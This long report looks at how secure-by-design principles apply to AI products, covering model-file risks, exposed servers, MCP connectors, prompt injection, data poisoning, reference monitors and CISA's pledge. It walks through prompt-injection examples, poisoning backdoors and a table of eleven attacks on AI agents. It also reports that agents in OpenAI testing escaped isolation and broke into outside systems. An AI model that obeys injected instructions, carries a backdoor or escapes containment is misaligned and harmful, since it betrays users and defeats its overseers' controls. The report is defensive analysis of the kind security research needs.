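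Hugging Face also scans pickle files for dangerous instructions. Qin and colleagues found that the scanner it uses raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models, and they found a way to hide malicious instructions that existing scanners did not track properly. Developers may also never see the warnings, or may ignore them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched open-source code for the names of 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged, and found 3,757 of them in more than 5,000 projects. In the code patterns they analysed, developers often switched protections off or trusted permissive defaults, and there was no sign that anyone checked where a model had come from. A flagged model is not necessarily malicious, and a name in a program doesn't prove that anyone ran the model, so the study measures exposure rather than attacks.

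### Servers and databases open to the internet

On 29 January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz announced that it had found an exposed database at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose R1 model had just made it famous (Crouse, *DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History*, 2025). According to Wiz, its researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses, noticed unusual open ports on two of them, and within minutes reached the database, which required no password. It held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. Anyone on the internet who found the database could have taken full control of it.

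The remedies are standard. The database should accept connections only from the company's internal network and require a login even there. Logs should leave out secret keys, so that anyone who obtains the logs can't use them to get into other systems. A company can also regularly scan its own public addresses, using the same method Wiz used, to find open ports before outsiders do.

Only DeepSeek, not its users, could secure the database, and it did so promptly after Wiz reported the exposure. Wiz did not establish how long the database had been open, whether anyone else had found it first, or whether DeepSeek's engineers had removed a protection or never added one. Wiz concluded that the immediate risks of AI applications come from the infrastructure around them. Wiz sells protection for such infrastructure, and one case cannot show what is typical, but this case fits Lai and Spring's point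 that an attacker does not need to fool a model if the systems around it are open.

Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, is safe by default because it accepts connections only from the same machine. But an owner who wants to reach it from elsewhere can change one setting, which may open it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. A stranger can use such a server to write spam at the owner's expense. Nearly half of the servers also offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other programs, so misuse could do much more harm than raising the owner's electricity bill.

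The total needs careful interpretation because about 36% of the servers appeared only once in the scans, and some 23,000 produced most of the activity. SentinelLABS also had no count of the installations that stayed private, so its figures cannot show how often the default fails. They do show that a safe default is not enough if the easiest way to relax it removes all the protection.

*Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) recommends that owners keep model servers local and put any remote access behind a login or a private network. That leaves the work to each owner. The developers of a model server could do more by making it refuse outside connections until the owner has set a password. Owners could still share the server with a colleague but would be much less likely to open it to everyone by accident.

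### Vulnerabilities in AI libraries

AI products depend on shared code libraries, so a flaw in one library can affect thousands of products. PyTorch's restricted loader, for example, has had serious flaws. One, CVE-2025-32434, allowed a crafted model file to get past the restriction and run code. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Another, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) rates at 8.8, let a crafted file corrupt the program's memory and perhaps run code. Developers who had followed the advice to turn on safe loading were exposed to both flaws until they updated PyTorch.

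PyTorch's developers released a patch each time. But a patch to a library reaches customers only after the maker of each product has adopted the new version, tested it and shipped an update. Anyone who installs PyTorch today gets the safe version by default, but an existing product stays on whatever version its maker chose. Many makers are evidently slow to update, since Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research that found that projects built on language models often depend on packages with known vulnerabilities. They also counted 185 software packages linked to projects that refer to flagged models, and developers who install such a package may take on the risk without knowing it.

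Designing a product to avoid a risky operation protects it better than patching does. A product that accepts only Safetensors files has no reason to pass an untrusted model to PyTorch's pickle loader, so neither flaw would have exposed it. Code that reads a simple data format can still contain bugs, but there are far fewer opportunities for them.

PyTorch has also changed a default in the feature that downloads models together with their code. Before version 2.11, the feature fetched and ran code from unfamiliar sources after showing only a warning. It now asks the user to confirm first, according to the release notes in PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*. This is an improvement, but the user still has to judge whether the code is safe, usually with little information.

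### Connectors between models and tools

A language model cannot look up an order or send an email unless somebody connects it to a program that can. The most common way to connect them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which provides a list of tools and their descriptions. The AI application passes the descriptions to the model, and when the model picks a tool, the application sends the model's request to the server. In the web shop, one MCP server might give the assistant access to the order database.

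The first version of the MCP standard did not require authentication, a check on who is connecting. This was reasonable for servers that run on the user's own computer, which is how most people first used MCP, but risky for servers that anyone on the internet can reach. In March 2025 the standard adopted OAuth, a common system that lets users give a program limited access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces further revisions in June and November 2025.

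The MCP standard gained a safe option within five months, but not as the default. The rules cover how a server should authenticate its users, but developers can still choose not to authenticate them at all. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 working MCP servers on the internet, and 40.55% of them offered their tools to anyone. Most of the open servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one exposed a company's internal customer database, with more than 5,000 records of names, phone numbers and addresses that the owner never meant to publish.

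Adding OAuth did not guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each. They could fully test only these 119 of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, so the result may not hold for the rest. Still, it suggests that a well-tested login component from the protocol's maintainers would protect more people than asking thousands of developers to build their own.

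Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further by testing the tools on 414 public servers in July 2026. He found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including SQL injection, the flaw in the web shop's login form. The same fix, a parameterized query, works whether the text comes from a visitor or a model. Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth. The share with no protection is lower, because some servers use fixed passwords or keys instead, as 29% did in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

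Requiring a login does not solve the problem of excessive permissions. Padilla counted 687 tools that could run operating-system commands with no access controls. Such tools are convenient because a developer can write one connector and use it for everything, but whoever controls the model's requests can then do anything the server can. This matters more for AI than for most software because an attacker may be able to steer a model by planting text in the material it reads (prompt injection).

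The remedy is least privilege. The shop's connector should offer two narrow tools, one that looks up the logged-in customer's orders and one that requests a refund, and its database account should have only the permissions those tools need. The server, not the model, should determine which customer is logged in. More than 20 AI and security experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked frameworks for agents' permissions third among the field's most important tasks. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

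A connector can also change after a customer has approved it. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined an August 2026 snapshot of the public MCP registry. Among servers with more than one version, 40.6% had silently changed what they offered, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. The protocol does not alert customers who have already installed the server. Many of these changes are probably routine updates, but a customer cannot tell which ones are. An AI application could store a hash of the approved tool list and the server's address, and ask the customer for approval again if either changes.

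### CVE records for AI products

CVE records work well for flaws like those in PyTorch. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, an authorised organisation, often the product's maker, assigns the number and publishes the record. OSV's entry for the memory flaw gives the details a customer needs: the product (PyTorch), the affected versions (all before 2.10.0), what an attacker could do, and the version that fixes the flaw. Software can compare these details with a list of what a company runs and identify what needs updating.

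The fit is worse when the fault lies in how a model behaves. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA argues that individual models therefore usually shouldn't get CVE records, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around them. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in the answer. But the CVE Program's AI working group has also emphasised that most issues arise in applications, according to CVE Board minutes.

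The group, formed in August 2024, has drafted a guide to which AI flaws should get records. According to the security company Zafran, one of the group's early conclusions is that a prompt injection generally does not qualify if it only gets past a model's content filter, but can qualify if it exposes personal data. For example, getting a shop's assistant to write a rude poem would not count, but getting it to reveal a stranger's address might. The assistant's maker can fix that second flaw in ordinary code by limiting which data the assistant can read.

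This approach is sensible where the application can contain the fault, but less so where the fault is in the model's weights. Suppose somebody has tampered with a popular model so that a certain phrase makes it give false answers. Every product built on that model inherits the problem, and separate records for each product would obscure the common cause. A single record for the model, as Lai and Spring wanted, would avoid that. NVIDIA's argument allows for this, since it covers only "most cases". For now, customers have to rely partly on private catalogues such as Protect AI's, which lists models with hidden backdoors by name and was the source of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues traced.

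### SBOMs for AI products

A CVE record helps only customers who know what their products contain. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA and partner agencies issued in July 2026, lists what an SBOM should give for each component, including its name, version, producer, identifier and hash. The SBOM must be in a format that software can process.

CISA applies these requirements to AI software but leaves the extra details AI needs to other guidance. The main source is a set of voluntary minimum elements for AI that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes CISA, published in May. It covers a product's models, the datasets behind them, the surrounding infrastructure and the security controls. For each model, the maker should state who produced it, how they trained it and which earlier model it came from.

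The model's ancestry may be the most useful of these details. Developers often train an existing model further, and the new model can keep the original's faults under a different name. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models derived from flagged ones. If an SBOM records ancestry, a customer can find out that a product depends on a flagged model even when that model's name appears nowhere in the product.

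The format works less well for models that a company rents. The maker of the shop's assistant never receives the model file, so it cannot compute the hash. The G7 group tells makers in this position to mark the hash as unknown. This is honest, but the assistant's maker still has no hash to help it notice when the supplier has changed the model.

Training data is the hardest part to list. The G7 group wants each dataset's name, content, origin, hash, sensitivity and licence. A maker can supply all of that for a file of 10,000 customer questions used to adapt a model. For a model trained on a large part of the web, giving the origin as "web crawling" would be accurate but would tell the customer almost nothing. A complete list of pages would be too long for anyone to check by hand, and some companies would refuse to publish it.

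Even with a perfect list, the maker would still have to decide what to do about bad data. If a library has a flaw, the maker replaces it with a corrected version. Deleting a malicious document from the training data, however, does not change a model that has already learned from it, and the maker may have to train the model again. The customer also cannot tell from the list whether one bad document among millions had any effect, so somebody has to test the model.

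## Weaknesses of the model itself and designs that limit the damage

Engineers know how to close an open database or replace a file format that can run code, but nobody has a complete fix for two weaknesses in the language model itself. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the model's training data. The most promising designs assume that attackers will sometimes succeed, and limit what the model can do when that happens.

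### Why a language model has no parameterized query

A parameterized query stops SQL injection by sending the database the command and the visitor's text separately, but a language model receives instructions and data together. When the shop's assistant handles a customer's email, the application joins the maker's instructions, the employee's request and the email into one text. The model processes this text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one, applying the same calculation to every token regardless of who wrote it.

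The UK's NCSC warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection can mislead developers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. Engineers can make a database keep the instructions it carries out separate from the data it stores, but a model doesn't distinguish between the two. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

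Developers can label the parts of the text, for example by marking where an email begins and ends, and train the model to ignore instructions inside the marks. But the model learns to respect the labels only from examples, so it is likely to ignore those instructions but isn't guaranteed to. David C describes such methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. CISA and the FBI had objected to character filters for SQL injection for similar reasons.

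Strict separation would also stop agents from doing tasks people want. A coding agent may have to learn how to use a program from its documentation, and an AI travel agent may have to follow links on a web page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three US universities and two security groups, points out that both involve following instructions found in data. Separation would not stop every attack either. If an email gives a false bank account number, an assistant can pay the wrong person without following any hidden instruction.

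David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an older term for a program tricked into using its privileges by someone who has fewer. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". A maker should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. If the answer is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

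### How well trained defences hold up

AI companies train their models to resist injected instructions, and the results have improved quickly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and against several families of models, which suggests a shared weakness more than a separate bug in each.

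A low attack success rate offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and to 63% within 100, about 13 times the single-attempt rate. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, those rates would be 38% (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 99%, so the model evidently resists some attacks much better than others.

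Later models resisted prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's finding that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

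No successes in 129 scenarios is an impressive result, but it doesn't prove that attacks can't succeed. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers also look for whatever the tests missed rather than choosing attacks at random. In November 2026, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider in realistic office tasks, though PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in the finding.

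The same model can resist attacks in one setting and be vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts only to 57.1%. Safeguards helped more in the browser, where Anthropic cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Buyers therefore need figures for their specific use and for repeated attempts, but few companies published them in spring 2026. VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

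More training of the same kind may not close the gap. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. Parameterized queries work equally well however many times an attacker tries, which is not true of any trained defence.

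### Data poisoning

An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Malicious documents in that text can give a model a backdoor, meaning the model behaves normally until a certain phrase (the trigger) appears. Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

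Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%, to poison it, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

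At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data, or about one token in 620,000. If poisoning had required 0.1% of the training data, as previously assumed, the attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

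Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. They taught Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well the backdoor worked, which again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Larger training sets may therefore make an attacker's job easier, because they offer more places to plant documents while the number needed stays about the same.

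The study does not demonstrate an attack on a commercial product. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent leak files might need more documents. Leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that companies do before release, and earlier studies of this question were inconclusive. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

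The usual protections only partly help. A hash cannot show that a document was harmless in the first place. A filter would have to find a few hundred malicious documents in a collection too large for people to read. Since a company can't be sure that its model has no backdoor, the system around it has to stay safe even if the model has one.

### Treating the model as untrusted

Before a program can open a file, the operating system checks whether it has permission, regardless of whether the program is sound, faulty or malicious. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should likewise treat the model in an agent as untrusted. The model can propose any action, but a separate component, the reference monitor, checks each proposal against a written policy and blocks whatever the policy forbids.

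A reference monitor works regardless of why the model proposed something harmful, whether the cause was an injected instruction, a backdoor, an ordinary mistake or a goal the developers never intended. The shop's assistant already has a small reference monitor if ordinary code rejects every refund above $50.

The researchers base the approach on five principles from older work on computer security. Two are on Saltzer and Schroeder's list: least privilege, and complete mediation, which here means that the monitor checks every action and the agent has no way round it. The other three are:

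- **Tamper resistance.** Neither the model nor anything it reads can change the monitor or the policy.
- **Secure information flow.** The system tracks sensitive data and stops it from reaching anyone who should not have it.
- **Allowance for human error.** The design takes into account that users misunderstand warnings, administrators write loose policies and developers make mistakes.

The researchers examined eleven attacks on AI products to test how well these principles explain real failures, and concluded that all eleven violated secure information flow. The table shows what each attack achieved and which other principles it violated, based on the paper's summary and its longer case descriptions.

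| Product | What the attack achieved | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory feature | Sent the user's later conversations to an attacker | Tamper resistance, least privilege |
| Claude Code | Sent secret keys from a developer's computer to an attacker | Least privilege |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Put private data into a link, which sent it to the attacker when clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
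| Devin, first attack | Opened the agent's whole file system to the internet | Least privilege |
| Devin, second attack | Leaked passwords and keys | Least privilege |
| Cursor | Leaked a developer's credentials | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance |
| Amp | Changed the agent's own settings so that it ran the attacker's commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | Took over a user's account | Complete mediation |
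| Command-line tools that use a model | Made the user's terminal carry out hidden commands | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copied personal details from a logged-in website to the attacker's page | Allowance for human error |
| Agents that operate a computer | Ran commands taken from a web page | Least privilege, allowance for human error |

A flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows why tracking data matters. The agent needed the user's approval to run many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but one harmless-looking command that could also send data out ran without approval. Requiring approval for that command too would have stopped this attack, but perhaps not a later one that used a different command. A system that tracked the secret keys themselves could have blocked them from leaving the computer, whichever command the agent used.

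Amp, another coding agent, had a simpler flaw, which was that it could edit the file listing the commands it was allowed to run. The maker can fix this with ordinary engineering by putting the file where the agent cannot write to it.

The eleven cases are better evidence of what caused the attacks than of what would prevent them. Nobody rebuilt the products according to the five principles to test whether the attacks would fail and the products would still be useful. The researchers also chose the cases, and ten of the eleven come from the published work of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger. Secure information flow is such a broad principle that almost any data theft violates it.

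### Designs that put this into practice

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent that stays safe even when its model is compromised. All six follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm.

The strictest pattern uses the model only to choose from a fixed list of actions. The shop's assistant could respond to a customer's message only by showing the last order, linking to the password page or starting a return. The results never go back to the model, so nothing in them can influence it. In a looser pattern, the agent settles its whole plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to a colleague, it plans to read the calendar and send one email. A hostile calendar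 entry can change the email's contents but cannot add a recipient.

Another pattern gives each file to a separate copy of the model, which may answer only yes or no, for example to whether the file is one of this month's invoices. A hostile file can be wrongly counted as an invoice but cannot affect how the agent treats the others. A fourth pattern deletes the user's message once the agent has turned it into a database query, so instructions hidden in the message cannot influence the reply.

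The fifth pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software passes the quarantined model's answers along in a form that the privileged model can use but not read.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, the system that develops this idea furthest. The privileged model writes a short program for the task, and a special interpreter runs it and enforces the policy.

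### A hostile email, worked through

Suppose the shop's manager tells an email assistant, "Send our printing company the file they ask for in their latest email." An attacker has broken into the printing company's mailbox. The latest email asks for the price list but also contains hidden instructions for the assistant to send the customer database instead, with a copy to another address.

In an ordinary agent, one model reads the manager's request and the email together. If the model follows the instructions hidden in the email, it already has the tools to find and send the database. An agent built like CaMeL would work as follows.

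**Writing the program.** The privileged model sees the manager's request but not the email. It writes something like this:

```
email = inbox.latest(sender = contacts["printer"])
name  = quarantined_model("Which file does this email ask for?", email)
file  = files.open(name)
mail.send(to = contacts["printer"], attachment = file)
```

The program is now fixed. It sends one email with one attachment, to an address from the shop's own contacts.

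**Reading the email.** The interpreter fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model, which returns the name of a file. The hidden lines may fool this model, but it has no tools and cannot change the program, so no copy goes to the other address. The model can still return `customers.csv` instead of the correct file, `prices.pdf`. If the fixed program were the only defense, it would then send the customer database to a mailbox the attacker controls.

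**Tracking the data.** To prevent this, the interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. The file name is labeled as coming from an outside email. The customer database is labeled as open only to the shop's staff, and the price list as already shared with the printing company.

**Checking the action.** The interpreter checks the policy before it sends anything. Suppose the policy allows a file to go only to people who already have permission to read it. The interpreter sends the price list without asking the manager, but it blocks the customer database or asks her to confirm the file and the address.

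The design applies the logic of the parameterized query outside the model. The program's structure is fixed first, and the email can supply only values, so the protection never depends on a model noticing that the email is hostile. Unlike in a parameterized query, a model still chooses one of those values, so the labels and the policy are necessary.

Some attacks would still get through. The email could make the assistant send last year's price list. If the task included writing a reply, the attacker could influence its wording, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a manipulated draft might carry hidden data or mislead a coworker. The policy also depends on correct labels. If somebody had once shared the customer database folder with the printing company for convenience, the policy would let the file through.

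### What the designs cost in usefulness

CaMeL makes an agent somewhat less capable. Debenedetti and colleagues report that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and personal tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. Newer models may write better programs and narrow the gap, but they will still be unable to plan for content they have not yet read.

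An average like this hides large differences between jobs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because a model that isn't allowed to see the results of a query can't judge whether they answer the question and try another query if they don't. The fixed list is the safest design, but the customer can't have any action that the designers forgot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on the current kind of language model.

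David C repeats a simpler rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For the shop, an email from a customer could then trigger only what that customer could do on the website, such as looking up their own order. The rule is easy to explain and to check, and a customer service assistant could probably still work under it. But it would rule out the printing company's request, because the company cannot open the shop's files itself.

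### What remains unsolved

A reference monitor can only enforce the policy it is given, and nobody knows how to write a reliable policy for open-ended tasks. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent gets a new task in everyday language each time. If a manager asks it to "prepare everything for the trade fair", somebody has to decide which files it may open, which websites it may visit and how much it may spend, and the answers may change as the work proceeds.

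A second model assigned to write the policy or judge each action can misread a request or fall for an attack just like the first. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore calls for a way to translate everyday language into formal rules and check that the two agree. This is difficult because a term like "sensitive data" means different things in different settings. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification of security properties, such as proving that an agent cannot leak data, ninth among the field's most important tasks.

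Tracking data is also difficult because when a model summarises ten documents, nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced which sentence, so the system has to give the summary the restrictions of all ten. After a few steps, almost everything the agent holds counts as both secret and untrusted, and the agent can no longer send anything to anyone. Researchers hope to measure each document's influence, for example by removing it and checking whether the agent acts differently, but until that works, somebody has to approve exceptions to the restrictions.

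The person asked to approve an AI system's actions is usually the user, who may approve anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will confirm unsafe actions, and that checking is harder by voice than on a screen. Even a careful user can miss data hidden in text that looks normal. Other users turn off approval requests. The attack on Cursor, a code editor, worked only if the developer had disabled approval for the relevant tool or switched to a mode that seldom asked for it.

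Asking more often would make this worse. In the example above, the manager sees a question only if a file is about to go to someone who has no right to read it, and the question names the file and the recipient. She is more likely to read that question than the twentieth request of the day to let the assistant open an email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites recent work on planning that reduces the number of approvals while keeping the agent useful.

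Another worry is that very capable agents will find holes in whatever contains them. During internal training and testing at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate between supposedly isolated environments and get round limits on their internet access. Without direction from an outside attacker, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The position paper attributes the failure to poor application of the principles, because the package service could make unauthorised requests on an agent's behalf.

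This diagnosis is fair, but it is only partly reassuring if a leading AI company overlooked such a route despite having strong reasons to contain its own agents. The researchers accept that containment is hard to build when it relies on large, general-purpose services. Their better argument is that engineers can inspect a written policy and tighten it step by step, whereas retraining a model to fix one weakness may change its behaviour elsewhere.

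### Whether AI is ordinary software

Lai and Spring's claim that AI is software holds up well as advice for building a product. Ordinary engineering would have prevented much of what went wrong in the eleven cases, and the designs that best limit prompt injection come from decades of work on operating systems and databases. A maker that treated its model as something entirely new would probably overlook these designs.

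The claim fails for the model itself, and this affects the central promise of secure by design. A maker can eliminate SQL injection from a product so that its customers never have to think about it, but it can only make prompt injection attacks rarer and limit their damage. Some risk remains as long as the model reads text from strangers and can act on it.

To take ownership of customers' security, AI makers must therefore decide how much power to give a component that they know attackers can sometimes control, a decision that database makers seldom face. Each additional tool makes an agent more useful and a successful attack more harmful. A maker that follows CISA's principles would ship the agent with few privileges, tell customers what risk remains and leave out features whose risk it cannot contain. Companies already sell agents with known weaknesses of this kind. David C recalls that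 websites adopted safer defaults against SQL injection only after about a decade of break-ins and leaks, and he fears that the same will happen as companies build language models into most of their products.

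## How CISA promoted the principles and what became of the programme

CISA could not order companies to change their products, so it had to persuade them. Three senior advisers led its Secure by Design programme: Jack Cable; Bob Lord, a former security executive at Yahoo; and Lauren Zabierek, who had run a cybersecurity project at Harvard. They tried several methods in turn, the most ambitious of which was a public pledge.

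### Publications, alerts and advice to buyers

The programme began with the white papers of April and October 2023, which agencies in other countries co-signed. A company that sells software internationally would therefore hear the same request from several governments. In *Vulnerable by design*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's web edition of the paper, the agencies ask for comments and announce listening sessions. The EU and the UK were also working on binding product security laws, which probably made companies take the joint advice more seriously than they would have taken advice from CISA alone.

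The idea became part of CISA's official plans in August 2023, when its Cybersecurity Strategic Plan described a future in which "technology products are secure by design and default". According to Redmond Channel Partner (2023), CISA would judge its success with software makers by whether they published detailed threat models and roadmaps, completed their CVE records, and attested that they followed NIST's development framework. These steps are easier to count than prevented break-ins, but a company can take all of them without making its product much safer.

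CISA also issued a series of alerts, each about one class of vulnerability, in which it told software makers to remove the cause rather than telling customers to install a patch, as security alerts usually do. In the alert on SQL injection, CISA cited the attacks on MOVEit customers to show how much harm a single preventable class could do. Such alerts only work when engineers already know how to eliminate the class. CISA could write one about model files that run code, since safer formats exist, but not about prompt injection, which has no complete remedy.

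It is hard to tell whether the alerts changed much. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE programme, identified 13 "unforgivable" defects in 2007. Easterly pointed out in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem* that ten of them were still on MITRE's 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. The list ranks weaknesses against each other, so it would have 25 entries even if all of them had become rarer. Still, if ten of the defects remained among the worst after 17 years, publicising the remedies had not been enough.

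CISA also tried to reach makers through their customers. In August 2024 it published "secure by demand" guidance, which lists questions for organisations to ask suppliers before buying. The questions test whether a supplier considers security from the earliest stages of development, as Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* explains. The owner of the web shop might ask the assistant's maker whether activity logs cost extra, or which vulnerability classes it has eliminated. A maker that ignores a government agency may listen when 50 customers ask the same thing. But the method gives customers more work and puts little pressure on suppliers when a small shop deals with a large one or when every rival gives equally vague answers.

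CISA published a Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in November 2023, the same month as the joint guidelines on secure AI development. The roadmap has five parts: using AI in CISA's own work, helping organisations adopt AI software that is secure by design, protecting critical infrastructure against malicious uses of AI, cooperating with other agencies and countries, and training or hiring staff who understand AI. It lists tasks for CISA and contains no requests for commitments from AI companies.

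### The seven goals of the pledge

In September 2023, six makers of school software, including PowerSchool and Instructure, signed CISA's first pledge and committed to the three principles, as reported in THE Journal's *CISA Launches Secure by Design Pledge with 6 Ed Tech Vendors* (2023). On 8 May 2024, at the RSA security conference in San Francisco, CISA announced a broader pledge with 68 signers and more specific goals.

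A company that signs CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promises to make a good-faith effort towards seven goals in the year after it signs. The pledge covers enterprise software, whether it runs on the customer's own computers or in the cloud, but not physical products such as connected devices. The table summarises the goals and some of the evidence that CISA suggested companies publish.

| Goal | What a signer promises to show within a year | Suggested evidence |
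|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Actions that measurably increase its use | The share of users who have it switched on, over time |
| Default passwords | Measurable progress in reducing passwords that every copy of a product shares | The number of products that still have them |
| Vulnerability classes | Actions towards a significant, measurable reduction in at least one class | CVE records sorted by root cause, or a roadmap |
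| Security patches | Actions that measurably increase how many customers install them | The share of users on each version |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | A published policy that permits public testing and protects researchers who act in good faith | The policy itself |
| CVE records | Accurate details of the weakness and product in every record, and prompt records for the most serious flaws | The records themselves |
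| Evidence of intrusions | A measurable improvement in customers' ability to find traces of a break-in | Rules on which logs customers get and how long the maker keeps them |

The goals on disclosure policies and CVE records specify an end result, so an outsider can check whether a company has reached it. The other five ask a company to improve on its own starting point. This lets small and large companies sign the same text, but a company could keep its promise by raising the use of multi-factor authentication from 3% of customers to 6%.

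The goal on vulnerability classes is the loosest. The signer chooses the class, and CISA accepts a published roadmap as a sign of progress, so a company could report progress before removing any flaws. Signers may also start with a few products and publish plans for the rest. A company that makes no measurable progress is "encouraged" to tell CISA what it tried and what got in the way, but need not tell the public.

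CISA originally proposed firmer commitments, but executives objected and worried that the agency was trying to regulate software security without the authority to do so, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Because CISA relied on companies to volunteer, it needed terms they would accept, and it evidently settled for weaker ones.

### What the pledge meant for AI, and which AI companies signed

None of the seven goals is specific to AI. If the maker of the shop's assistant signed the pledge, it might require the shop's staff to log in with a second factor, and it might provide free logs that help the shop trace a fraudulent refund. But it would have promised nothing about prompt injection, poisoned training data, the assistant's privileges or the protection of model weights.

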